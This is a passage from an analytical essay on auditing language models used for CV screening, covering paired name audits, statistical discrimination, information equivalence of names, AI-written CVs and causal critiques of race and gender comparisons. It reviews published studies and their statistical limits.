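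Taken at face value, these weights imply that the group effects depend heavily on skill. Among candidates with average skills, the models pick a woman over an equal man 53 times in 100. That would rise to about 56 for candidates with skills one standard deviation above average and fall to about 50 for those one standard deviation below. Disabled candidates would win about 52 times in 100 at the higher skill level and 45 at the lower one. The average penalty therefore combines a small advantage for highly skilled disabled candidates with a larger disadvantage for less skilled ones.

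Economists have a theory that could produce this pattern. **Statistical discrimination** means using group membership to guess at ability that the employer can't see. In a standard version, the employer's estimate of a candidate's ability is

estimate = (1 − r) × m + r × s

where s is the ability that the CV suggests, m is the average ability the employer expects in the candidate's group, and r is how reliable the employer considers the CV, from 0 to 1. An employer with no useful evidence (r = 0) relies entirely on the group average. One who trusts the CV completely (r = 1) ignores the group.

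Two groups can fare differently because an employer expects their average ability to differ or because it considers one group's CVs more reliable than the other's. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) studies how these causes interact. As an example of the second, it cites evidence that scores on the SAT, an American university admission test, predict academic ability less well for poorer students than for richer ones.

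Suppose an employer expects an average of 50 in both groups, but uses r = 0.5 for group A and r = 0.8 for group B. A strong candidate whose CV suggests 70 gets an estimate of 60 in group A and 66 in group B. A weak candidate whose CV suggests 30 gets 40 in group A and 34 in group B. The averages are equal, yet the employer treats almost every candidate differently because of their group. The models reward skill more among women, Black and disabled candidates, which looks like a higher r for these groups.

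Candidates without work experience allow a test of m. Their CVs had no experience section, and so no general skills, which were listed there. This left the models with less evidence to judge them by. If a model expects less of a group, that group should do worse here.

| Group | Effect when the CV shows experience | Effect when it shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.136 | +0.096 |
| Black candidates | +0.094 | +0.075 |
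| Disabled candidates | −0.072 | −0.121 |

The changes for women and disabled candidates are statistically significant, but the change for Black candidates is not. The disability result fits the theory well, since the penalty is larger when the models have less information about the candidates. The result for women fits only partly. If gender affected the models' choices only by lowering their estimates of women's qualifications, women would be at a disadvantage when evidence is missing. They still have an advantage, which some direct preference for women would explain.

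Wang and colleagues argue that these patterns resemble human discrimination, but the human evidence is mixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated the opposite, that a better CV helped white applicants more than Black ones, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

Unequal weights don't explain the disability penalty either. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for a disabled candidate with average qualifications, the extra reward for qualifications after post-training adds 0.037 to the log odds, while the effect of missing experience subtracts 0.015. Together these would leave disabled candidates slightly better off, but post-training worsened their overall position by 0.053. Most of the change must therefore come from something else, such as a direct effect of the disability label.

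It is also unknown whether the models' guesses about real people are accurate. The guesses are wrong in the experiment, because the researchers gave every group the same CVs.

### Different weights with almost no average effect

The Malt study shows how such differences can occur when the average effect is close to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model the platform used at the time. They created 10,800 profiles of full-stack web developers and 16 project briefs from French clients, and had the model score all 172,800 profile-and-brief pairs in a full factorial design. The model rated the chance of being hired from 0 to 10, three times per pair, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3.

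First names signalled a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. On average, a female name raised the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic name by 0.001, but neither effect was statistically significant. By comparison, too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, having no history on the platform by 1.2, and having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's by 0.06.

The weights nevertheless differed by group. An Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points for a freelancer who matched the brief perfectly. But the model penalised Arab men 0.071 points less for having too little experience, so an otherwise perfect candidate with this weakness scored 0.045 points higher with an Arabic name. It penalised them 0.068 points more for having no history on the platform, so an otherwise perfect newcomer scored 0.094 points lower with an Arabic name. These differences largely cancel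 in the average.

Women had no disadvantage against men whose profiles otherwise matched. The model penalized women more than men for lacking experience in the client's industry and for asking for less than the client's daily rate, but less for lack of experience, a high rate and having only a bachelor's degree.

Freelancers with a bachelor's degree started 0.10 points behind those with a master's, but the model penalised them 0.066 points less for having too little experience and 0.043 points less for wanting remote work when the client didn't. Education also changed the effect of names. The disadvantage of having a bachelor's degree was 0.011 points larger for Arab men and 0.014 points smaller for women.

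All these differences are small. Even the 0.094 points that an Arab newcomer loses are only 7% of a standard deviation, and less than a tenth of the penalty for being a newcomer at all. A sum of separate effects, with no interactions, explained 90% of the variation in scores. Some of the smaller differences may also be false positives, because Hoffmann and colleagues tested dozens of interactions with standard errors clustered by brief, and there were only 16 briefs. Such standard errors usually need about 50 clusters.

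They are right that an audit should look beyond averages, but "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" seems too strong for effects of this size. The results also don't fit simple statistical discrimination. The model was harsher on Arab men without a record on the platform, which could reflect lower expectations, but it was more lenient when they lacked experience.

The model gave more weight to both names and education when it ranked three developers for the same project instead of scoring them one at a time. This suggests that Wang and colleagues' forced choices may produce larger group effects than scoring would. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring for writers of search-optimised web content, female names lowered the score significantly on average, even though most freelancers in that field are women. If Malt had audited only its developers, it would have missed this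 penalty.

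## Identical applications under different names: what a name tells a model

Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race outright. Real job applications seldom do that, but nearly all include a name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan tested the effect of the name alone. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of fictitious CVs for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two CVs in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The names came from lists used in earlier studies of human employers by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues.

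Each of 14 models, run at temperature zero, played a hiring manager who received one CV at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The prompt gave only the company, job title, location and date of each advertisement, so using real vacancies adds less realism than it may seem to.

### Pairs that get different answers

If both CVs in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap between the groups. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the audit, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

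McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a split. If neither group had an advantage, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and we would expect 698 to go each way, give or take about 19. The test statistic is

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

where the −1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test treats all pairs as independent, although four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

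Pairing makes the audit much more sensitive. An audit with unrelated CVs would need almost three times as many CVs to get an equally narrow interval for GPT-3.5-turbo, and more than twenty times as many for Gemma 4, whose answers differed in only 2% of pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap between applicants with Black and white names is about as large, in percentage points, as the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers. But those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while the model advanced 91%, rejecting about 10% of those with Black names and 8% of those with white names. On the log-odds scale, the model's gap is more than twice the employers'.

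McNemar's test detects only a tilt towards one group. A model that ignored names and always repeated its answers would have no discordant pairs, yet GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had 2,803. They split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421, so the racial gap was close to zero. The model advanced only 13% of applicants, so nearly half of those it advanced had a twin it rejected. Some names may do better than others for reasons unrelated to race, or race may help in some jobs and hurt in others. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain many of the discordant pairs, since temperature zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. An auditor could measure that variation by submitting each CV twice under the same name.

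The same model advanced 45% of applicants in the gender part of the audit, which used the same prompt and similar CVs. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is far larger than any produced by changing the name.

### The later models

The estimates for all 13 later models favoured Black names. Nine were statistically significant, and seven remained so after a correction for testing 14 models. The table shows half of the panel.

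| Model | Released | Share advanced | Advantage of white names (points) | 95% interval | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to 0.02 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 8.1% |
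| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to 0.21 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues sort the later models into those with no gap and those with a reversed gap. This division is partly arbitrary, since Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash fall into different groups although their results are practically the same.

Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

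Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. But the claim about time rests on a single model from 2023, so we can't separate the effect of its age from that of its other peculiarities, such as its unusual leniency. The 13 later models show no clear trend. The two largest advantages for Black names are in models from July 2024 and April 2026, and there are gaps near zero in every year. They also suggest that OpenAI's models are now approaching neutrality, but this depends mainly on a difference of 0.47 points between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, which is only just significant on its own.

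The newest of the 14 models in the audit came out in April 2026, and many of the 14 are the small, cheap versions in their families. No published name audit seems to have tested hiring decisions by models released since then.

### Three audits of GPT-3.5

Two other audits tested GPT-3.5 and got different results, which weakens the case for a reversal further.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and the transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They changed the name, pronouns and title, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random. The model summarised the applicant's strengths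 and weaknesses, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire them. Since every real applicant appears in all eight groups, the average difference in ratings between groups is close to a population AMCE for this district's applicants.

The models generally rated women a little above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants a little above white ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports the same pattern, and its supplemental material shows differences in hiring rates of a few percentage points. The 11 models in that version include Claude 2, which also dates from 2023, so GPT-3.5 wasn't the only model of its generation available to test.

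An and colleagues downloaded 25,000 real CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. They created each fictitious applicant by combining a random name with work experience, education and skills drawn at random from the real distributions. Each attribute is therefore realistic, but the combinations may not be.

| Audit | GPT-3.5's answer | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | White names ahead by 2.1 percentage points | Men ahead by 1.9 percentage points |
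| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly ahead | Women slightly ahead |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men 0.30 points behind white men, Black women 0.16 ahead of white women | Women ahead by 0.45 points |

The audits' results may differ in direction because they measure the effect of names on different applicants. When a model advances 91% of applicants, a name can only change the outcome for those near the bottom. An and colleagues' main threshold let through about 35%, and Gaebler and colleagues found the largest gaps at their highest threshold. A model that penalised Black names among weak applicants and rewarded them among strong ones could produce results in both directions. This is speculative, but An and colleagues could test it with their existing scores, which cover the whole range.

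Several other design differences seem less important. Gaebler and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-3.5 without the written summary, without the interview transcripts, and with a mostly white district in West Virginia in place of the diverse Texas one. The pattern persisted each time, and also when they told the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination. An and colleagues' baseline prompt contained only the job title, and their results held when they added a full job advertisement.

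The wording of a job advertisement may still matter in other models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that non-white candidates were favored when the advertisement used inclusive language and disadvantaged when it used the language of "cultural fit". Gao and colleagues did not include either kind of language in their prompts.

The audits may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues give a release date of May 2023. But different versions can't explain every disagreement of this kind. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV-screening studies that used the same version, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

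The later models raise a similar problem. An and colleagues reported in VoxDev that most of the five models they tested, including four newer than GPT-3.5, penalised Black men. Gao and colleagues found no later model that significantly favoured white names. The two findings could both be right if Black women gained at least as much as Black men lost. Gao and colleagues matched each pair on gender, so they could calculate the racial gap separately for men and women, but they report only the combined figure.

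Results differ even more across tasks. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) used models that turn texts into lists of numbers to measure how similar each CV was to a job description, rather than asking for a judgement. It treated the most similar CVs as selected. White names did better in 85.1% of its tests and Black names in 8.6%, according to Brookings. These percentages show how often one group came out ahead, but not by how much. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. Names associated with Black women got the worst outcomes, although Black women had the highest scores in An and colleagues' audit of GPT-3.5.

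I would trust each of these results only for its own model and task, not as a guide to how language models treat Black names in general. To explain the disagreements, researchers would need to vary the name list, the applicants and the answer format independently in one fixed version of a model.

### What else a name suggests

Even if every audit reproduced a gap, race might not be the cause, because the effect of race is mixed with the effects of whatever else a name suggests, such as social class, age, religion or a foreign background.

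Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition that a test like this has to meet. Two versions of a profile are **information equivalent** if they lead the reader to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. Write Bₖ(1) for the reader's belief about some other attribute k when the applicant has a Black name, and Bₖ(0) for the belief when the name is white. Information equivalence means that Bₖ(1) = Bₖ(0) for every k. If it fails, and the effects simply add up, then

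measured gap = effect of race + Σₖ wₖ × [Bₖ(1) − Bₖ(0)]

where wₖ is the weight of attribute k in the decision. Suppose a reader thinks that 60% of people with a certain Black name grew up poor, and 20% of people with a certain white name. If the reader takes off 5 points for a poor childhood, the Black name costs 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, even if the reader doesn't care about race at all.

Randomising the names doesn't change what a reader infers from them. Dafoe and colleagues expect people who are told about one attribute to infer others that accompany it in the real world. They check this with placebo tests, which ask respondents about attributes that should be the same in both versions. In one experiment, they told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. Respondents who read that it was a democracy also thought it more likely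 to be rich, mostly Christian and an American ally.

Names signal more than race to people, too. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 44,000 ratings of 600 names by 4,026 Americans. Respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names, and that people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens. Johfre found that most of 228 American names also strongly suggest an age, and that people are much more likely to take older-sounding names for white than for Black.

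Sometimes a name doesn't convey the intended group. In *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?*, 990 Belgians rated Belgian, Moroccan, Turkish, Congolese and Polish names, and mostly distinguished only the Belgian names from the rest. An audit that used the Moroccan names on these people might measure their reaction to foreigners in general rather than to Moroccans in particular.

These ratings come from people, and a language model may have learned different associations, so auditors can run placebo tests on the model itself. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models they tested for each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended group over 90% of the time in most cases. Asking about class, age and citizenship in the same way would reveal some of the unintended signals. A model's answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the same association affects its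 hiring decisions, but it would show which associations to worry about.

### Stating more about the applicant

Hainmueller and colleagues' remedy for aliasing is to state more attributes in the profile, which blocks some of these inferences. A graduation year shows an applicant's approximate age whatever their name, and a line about work authorisation removes most doubts about citizenship.

Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. In the basic version, the name also changed what respondents believed about the applicant's work history and criminal record. Most of these differences shrank when the description rated the applicant as a "poor" or "excellent" worker. But the name still affected respondents' beliefs about whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

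Stating an attribute mostly corrects beliefs about that attribute and closely related ones. Beliefs about childhood income or plans for children are hard to correct this way, because CVs don't mention these things and adding them would make the profiles look strange. Stating an attribute can also introduce new differences. If a reader thinks one applicant had a harder start in life, the same degree may suggest more determination in that applicant than in the other.

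Dafoe and colleagues get better results with scenarios in which chance visibly decides the attribute, such as a lottery for childcare places, because readers can't infer anything about the person from a lottery result. Auditors can't use this method for race because no lottery assigns it.

### More names per group

In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) had people rate 336 first names on 26 traits. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so an audit with one or two names per group may mostly measure the quirks of those names.

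Using more names averages out the peculiarities of individual names. If the effects of individual names on a score have a standard deviation of s, and each group has m names, they add 2s²/m to the variance of the difference between two groups. When s is 1 point, this contributes a standard error of 0.7 points with four names per group and 0.3 points with twenty. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty combinations of first name and surname for each group. They found only small differences between individual names, and allowing for these hardly changed the estimates for race and gender.

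Averaging over many names can't remove an association that most names in a group share. If nearly all the Black names in an audit suggest a poorer background than the white names, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture of race and class. An auditor can use people's ratings of the names to choose Black and white names that seem alike on income and education, or to check whether the gap in decisions shrinks among such names. However, the chosen names may be less typical of the real applicants.

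### Names or explicit labels

A label such as "Black" avoids the peculiarities of names, but it doesn't make profiles information equivalent, because a reader can also infer poverty from race. Suppose the reader in the earlier example thinks that 30% of all Black applicants grew up poor and 20% of all white applicants did. An audit with labels would find a gap of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, compared with 2 points for the names.

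The half point is statistical discrimination by race, which Kline and colleagues count as disparate treatment. The other 1.5 points come from what the reader associates with that particular name apart from race. These effects would average out if an audit used each name as often as it occurs in its racial group, but auditors choose distinctive names because many common names are weak signals of race.

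Names show more directly what happens to real applicants who have them, including any penalty for sounding poor, while labels are less realistic but come closer to measuring the effect of race. *Evaluation of Bias Towards Medical Professionals in Large Language Models* (2024) used both signals with the same CV templates, stating race and gender in some versions and implying them through the name in others, so the two signals can be compared on the same applicants.

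A CV with no name is a poor baseline for measuring discrimination. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, one version of Claude scored a well-qualified human resources applicant higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none. Comparing only the Black names with the nameless CV would have suggested favouritism towards Black applicants, even though names from all three groups raised the score.

Deleting the names from real applications doesn't necessarily remove the group difference. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the 801 teaching applications, the ratio between the groups' selection rates changed relatively little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender accurately from what remained. *Beyond the Name* (2026) likewise recovered applicants' ethnic and cultural background from CVs without names, though it notes that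 this doesn't prove an effect on hiring. An audit that changes only names would miss any penalty for the remaining clues, such as a group's way of writing.

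## CVs written and then screened by AI: when the correlated attribute belongs to the group difference

Auditors who change only the name on a CV assume that the rest of it would have stayed the same. That is doubtful when applicants ask a chatbot to write their CVs, because the chatbot may write a different CV if the prompt indicates that the applicant is a woman. *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) followed fictitious applicants through both the writing and the screening of their CVs.

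Six language models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, and the researchers assigned each applicant's gender at random in the prompt, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). That is 60 CVs per model in each occupation. Language models then scored the CVs and recommended salaries. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that the six included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded.

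The CVs the model wrote for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra tasks, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to predict which gender each CV was written for. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Gaebler and colleagues had already inferred gender from real teaching applications without names. But real men and women have different careers, so their applications would differ somewhat whoever wrote them. The PNAS study assigned gender at random, so only the prompt can have produced a systematic difference in wording. The wording is therefore a rare case of a correlated attribute whose origin we know exactly.

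The 81% doesn't show that a screening model reacts to the wording. A classifier trained for this one purpose will use any regularity it can find, including some that don't affect a screening model's score, and CVs from six models are probably more regular than CVs from thousands of people.

Earlier studies found larger differences in content. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 CVs per gender for 54 occupations. It made the women younger and less experienced, then gave their CVs lower scores. In *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), GPT-3.5 also gave women less experience, and it added signs of being an immigrant, such as foreign degrees, to the CVs of Asian and Hispanic applicants. The model had to invent careers in those experiments, whereas real applicants supply their own. In the PNAS study, the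 differences in content shrank when the prompt included detailed education and experience.

A writing tool may treat women and men differently without knowing their gender. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins study in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. If the same happens with CVs, the way a woman words her request could affect the text she gets back.

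### Separating the wording from the stated gender

Suppose a model writes CVs for an electrician's job, half for men and half for women. The auditor then submits every CV twice, once with the applicant described as a man and once as a woman. These average scores are invented:

| | Screener reads "man" | Screener reads "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| CV written for a man | 80 | 79 |
| CV written for a woman | 78 | 76 |

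Each row compares identical documents, so differences along a row come from the stated gender alone. Women lose 1 point on the first kind of CV and 2 on the second, an average of 1.5. Each column holds the stated gender fixed and changes the text. CVs with the women's wording get 2 points less when the stated gender is male and 3 less when it is female, an average of 2.5.

Without any swapping, women would get the women's CVs and men the men's, and the gap would be 76 − 80 = −4 points. The two average effects sum to this gap. There is also an interaction of −1 point, because the women's wording lowers the score more when the screener reads "woman".

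The PNAS study found that models could rate the same document differently when the researchers replaced "woman" with "man", and that the wording also influenced the scores.

Stating a gender on every CV is important for measuring the effect of wording, because otherwise a penalty for the word "helpful" could be a penalty for the gender that the screener infers from it.

Wording can affect who gets an interview even when it adds no new facts. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had three open models rewrite real CVs from before ChatGPT to suit real job postings, then ranked the CVs by similarity to the posting. One rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences had no support in the original CV, but after Pappalardo replaced or removed those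 sentences, more than a third of the original top five were still missing from the top five. The experiment didn't examine gender, and a similarity score is a cruder screener than a language model asked for a judgement.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Across all 98 occupations, women and men received almost the same average score. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass than men.

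Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, thinks the cancellation explains why earlier audits contradicted each other, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). It probably explains some of the disagreement. But every instruction-tuned model that Wang and colleagues tested favoured women on average across 177 occupations. The CVs in that study didn't differ in wording by gender, and the models had to choose between two candidates, so the mix of occupations is only one possible reason for the contrast.

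An average near zero also depends on how much weight each occupation gets. For example, two occupations of equal size might have 10% and 90% women, and the effect of being a woman might be −2.7% in the first and +2.7% in the second. With equal weights, the average effect is zero. Weighted by where women work, it is 0.1 × (−2.7) + 0.9 × 2.7, or about +2.2%. Weighted by where men work, the effect of being a man is also about +2.2%. Most people would benefit from their gender, while the few who apply for work that their own gender seldom does would be disadvantaged.

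Two other studies support this pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) wrote more than 14,000 CVs for the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and stated gender, which isolates the effect of the label. Women's CVs scored higher when labelled as men's for jobs such as truck driver, and men's CVs scored higher when labelled as women's for nursing and primary teaching. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) used 332,044 job advertisements and several mid-sized open models, and also found fewer callbacks for women in male-dominated occupations and more in female-dominated ones.

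This agreement matters because a researcher with 98 occupations could keep dividing them in different ways until a pattern appeared. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) is the PNAS study's registration, filed two and a half years before publication. It lists gender differences in CV content and in screening rates as the main outcomes, but the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers had planned to split the results by the share of women.

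Asking the models to be gender neutral left the gaps almost unchanged, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. Detailed information about the applicant had made the CVs more alike, but it didn't remove the bias in scoring them.

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the pay gap between men and women is especially large. When only names indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 recommended more.

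### When the decision-maker learns the applicant's gender

In the electrician example, an auditor could report a gender effect of −1.5 points with the wording held fixed or −4 points with the wording allowed to vary. Auditors face the same choice with schooling or dialect. If these differ because of group membership, holding them fixed may isolate discrimination or may leave part of it out of the estimate.

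In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a rule for deciding whether a correlated attribute belongs to the group difference. They study perceived race or sex, as audits usually do, and define the "treatment" as occurring when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. An analyst may hold fixed whatever was settled before that moment, but not what the decision-maker did afterwards.

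Under this rule, whether to hold the CV's wording fixed depends on the step being audited. The screener first receives the applicant's gender in the finished CV, after the wording has been set, so the auditor should hold the wording fixed. The screener's effect is then −1.5 points. The writing model receives the gender in the prompt, before it writes the CV, so the wording is part of its response to that information. The effect of the writing and screening steps together, which includes the wording, is −4 points.

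The strongest argument for the approach is that it requires auditors to specify whose behaviour they are testing and keeps them from blaming or crediting that decision-maker for what others did earlier. It also fits the law on disparate treatment.

Dividing the work this way can leave nobody responsible for part of the harm. An employer's screener that marks down "helpful" applies the same rule to everyone, so an audit for disparate treatment won't count the 2.5 points against the employer, though they could still matter as disparate impact. The tool that wrote the CV did treat women differently, but the applicant chose that tool, and its maker isn't the employer. Under Greiner and Rubin's rule, an auditor should test the two products together as well as separately if applicants commonly encounter one after the other.

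The rule works less well when the wording itself reveals the applicant's gender. If a CV has no name or gender label, an auditor can't change the perceived gender without changing the words. It might help to stop treating gender as a single attribute that the auditor switches.

### Varying one part at a time

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow's *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016) treats race as a collection of elements, including skin colour, names, dialect, neighbourhood, income and social norms. Researchers cannot change race as a whole in an experiment, but they can change many of its elements. One type of study exposes decision-makers to a single element, as a name audit does. Another compares people within one racial group who differ in some element, such as where they live.

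An auditor who takes this view would cross names, dialect, neighbourhood and college in a factorial design and report an AMCE for each, rather than a single effect of race. The main advantage is practical, because a penalty for a dialect and a penalty for a neighbourhood have different remedies, and an employer can't tell from a single racial gap which one to fix.

The best-known study of this kind in language models is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave five families of models, up to GPT-4, pairs of short texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and compared the adjectives, jobs and court verdicts that the models associated with the writers. Some of the pairs had the same meaning, and the prompts didn't mention race.

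The newer models mostly chose favourable adjectives, such as "intelligent", when the prompts asked about Black people directly, but they chose words such as "ignorant" for writers of African American English. They also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In a mock trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. Among defendants convicted of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of the others. Training on human feedback had improved the models' associations with Black people when the prompts named them, but it hadn't removed the prejudice about dialect.

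An audit that used only the label "Black" could therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong. Auditors can't treat the label effect as a minimum, because other signals may not add to it.

Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and their prompts were far from ordinary recruitment. The models saw no CV and matched people with occupations based on a sentence or two, much of it from social media. Few applicants write a CV in dialect, though dialect may well appear in the transcript of a recorded interview.

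A later study, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), compared sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German. Like the American study, it found bias against dialect speakers, and this held for every model tested, both in choosing adjectives and in making decisions. Unlike in the American study, describing someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing text in the dialect. One plausible reason is that developers train models to avoid prejudice about race and focus much less on prejudice about regional dialects. The German result also suggests that some of the effect in the American study could be prejudice against non-standard language in general, which would still put many Black applicants at a disadvantage.

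In Sen and Wasow's approach, the effect of one element can depend on the rest of the bundle. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner, and a colleague advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The firm objected to assertiveness that it might well have accepted in a man. Averaging the effect of assertiveness over men and women would understate the penalty for women. A factorial audit can detect this difference if it estimates interactions, but someone still has to decide which elements belong in the bundle.

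### Whether the comparison describes race or sex at all

Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to these audits as a whole in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy goes around New York made up as a white man. Kohler-Hausmann argues that auditors treat race like the make-up, a surface feature they can change while the person underneath stays the same, when it is a social status that consists partly of the meanings and unequal relations attached to it. An auditor who holds all of these fixed and changes a word on a form has changed little of what makes race matter, but if the auditor lets them vary, the two applicants are no longer otherwise identical.

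Chastity Jones, a Black woman, lost a job offer from an insurance claims company because she wouldn't cut her dreadlocks. In 2016 a federal appeals court found no racial discrimination, reasoning that the grooming policy was race-neutral and that a hairstyle can be changed. A paired test would probably have supported the company, since a white applicant with dreadlocks would have been turned away too. Someone who shares Kohler-Hausmann's view would reply that the policy mainly affects a hairstyle closely tied to being Black, and that a paired test that holds hair fixed removes what is in dispute.

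Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to computer science in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Many researchers in that field draw diagrams in which one arrow runs from sex to, say, the choice of a university department, and another from the department to admission. They then ask what would happen if one arrow were removed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of these arrows don't represent causes, because certain choices and traits are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, just as having three sides is part of being a triangle. An analyst therefore can't change a person's sex and leave those choices and traits as they were.

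The strongest point is that no statistical rule can choose the fair comparison, because holding an attribute fixed assumes that the decision-maker may legitimately use it, and that is a moral and legal judgement. An auditor persuaded by this would list the ways in which women's CVs differ from men's and ask whether each difference is relevant to the job. The auditor would also compare applicants with the characteristics that usually go together, as Bohren and colleagues did with their third set of CVs, as well as artificial pairs that differ only in gender.

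Naftali Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) defends a role for audits. A researcher can change the name on a CV without settling what race is, and a difference in callbacks can be evidence that race affects the decision through that signal. This evidence requires the two names to be information equivalent, but it doesn't require a world in which the applicant has another race.

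Weinberger's reply seems right about the measurement, especially for language models, because the auditor can change any word of the input text and the resulting change in the score is well defined. The critics' argument is stronger against how auditors describe the result. The −1.5 points are the effect of writing "woman" instead of "man" on a finished CV, and calling them the full effect of gender on the applicant's chances would be misleading.

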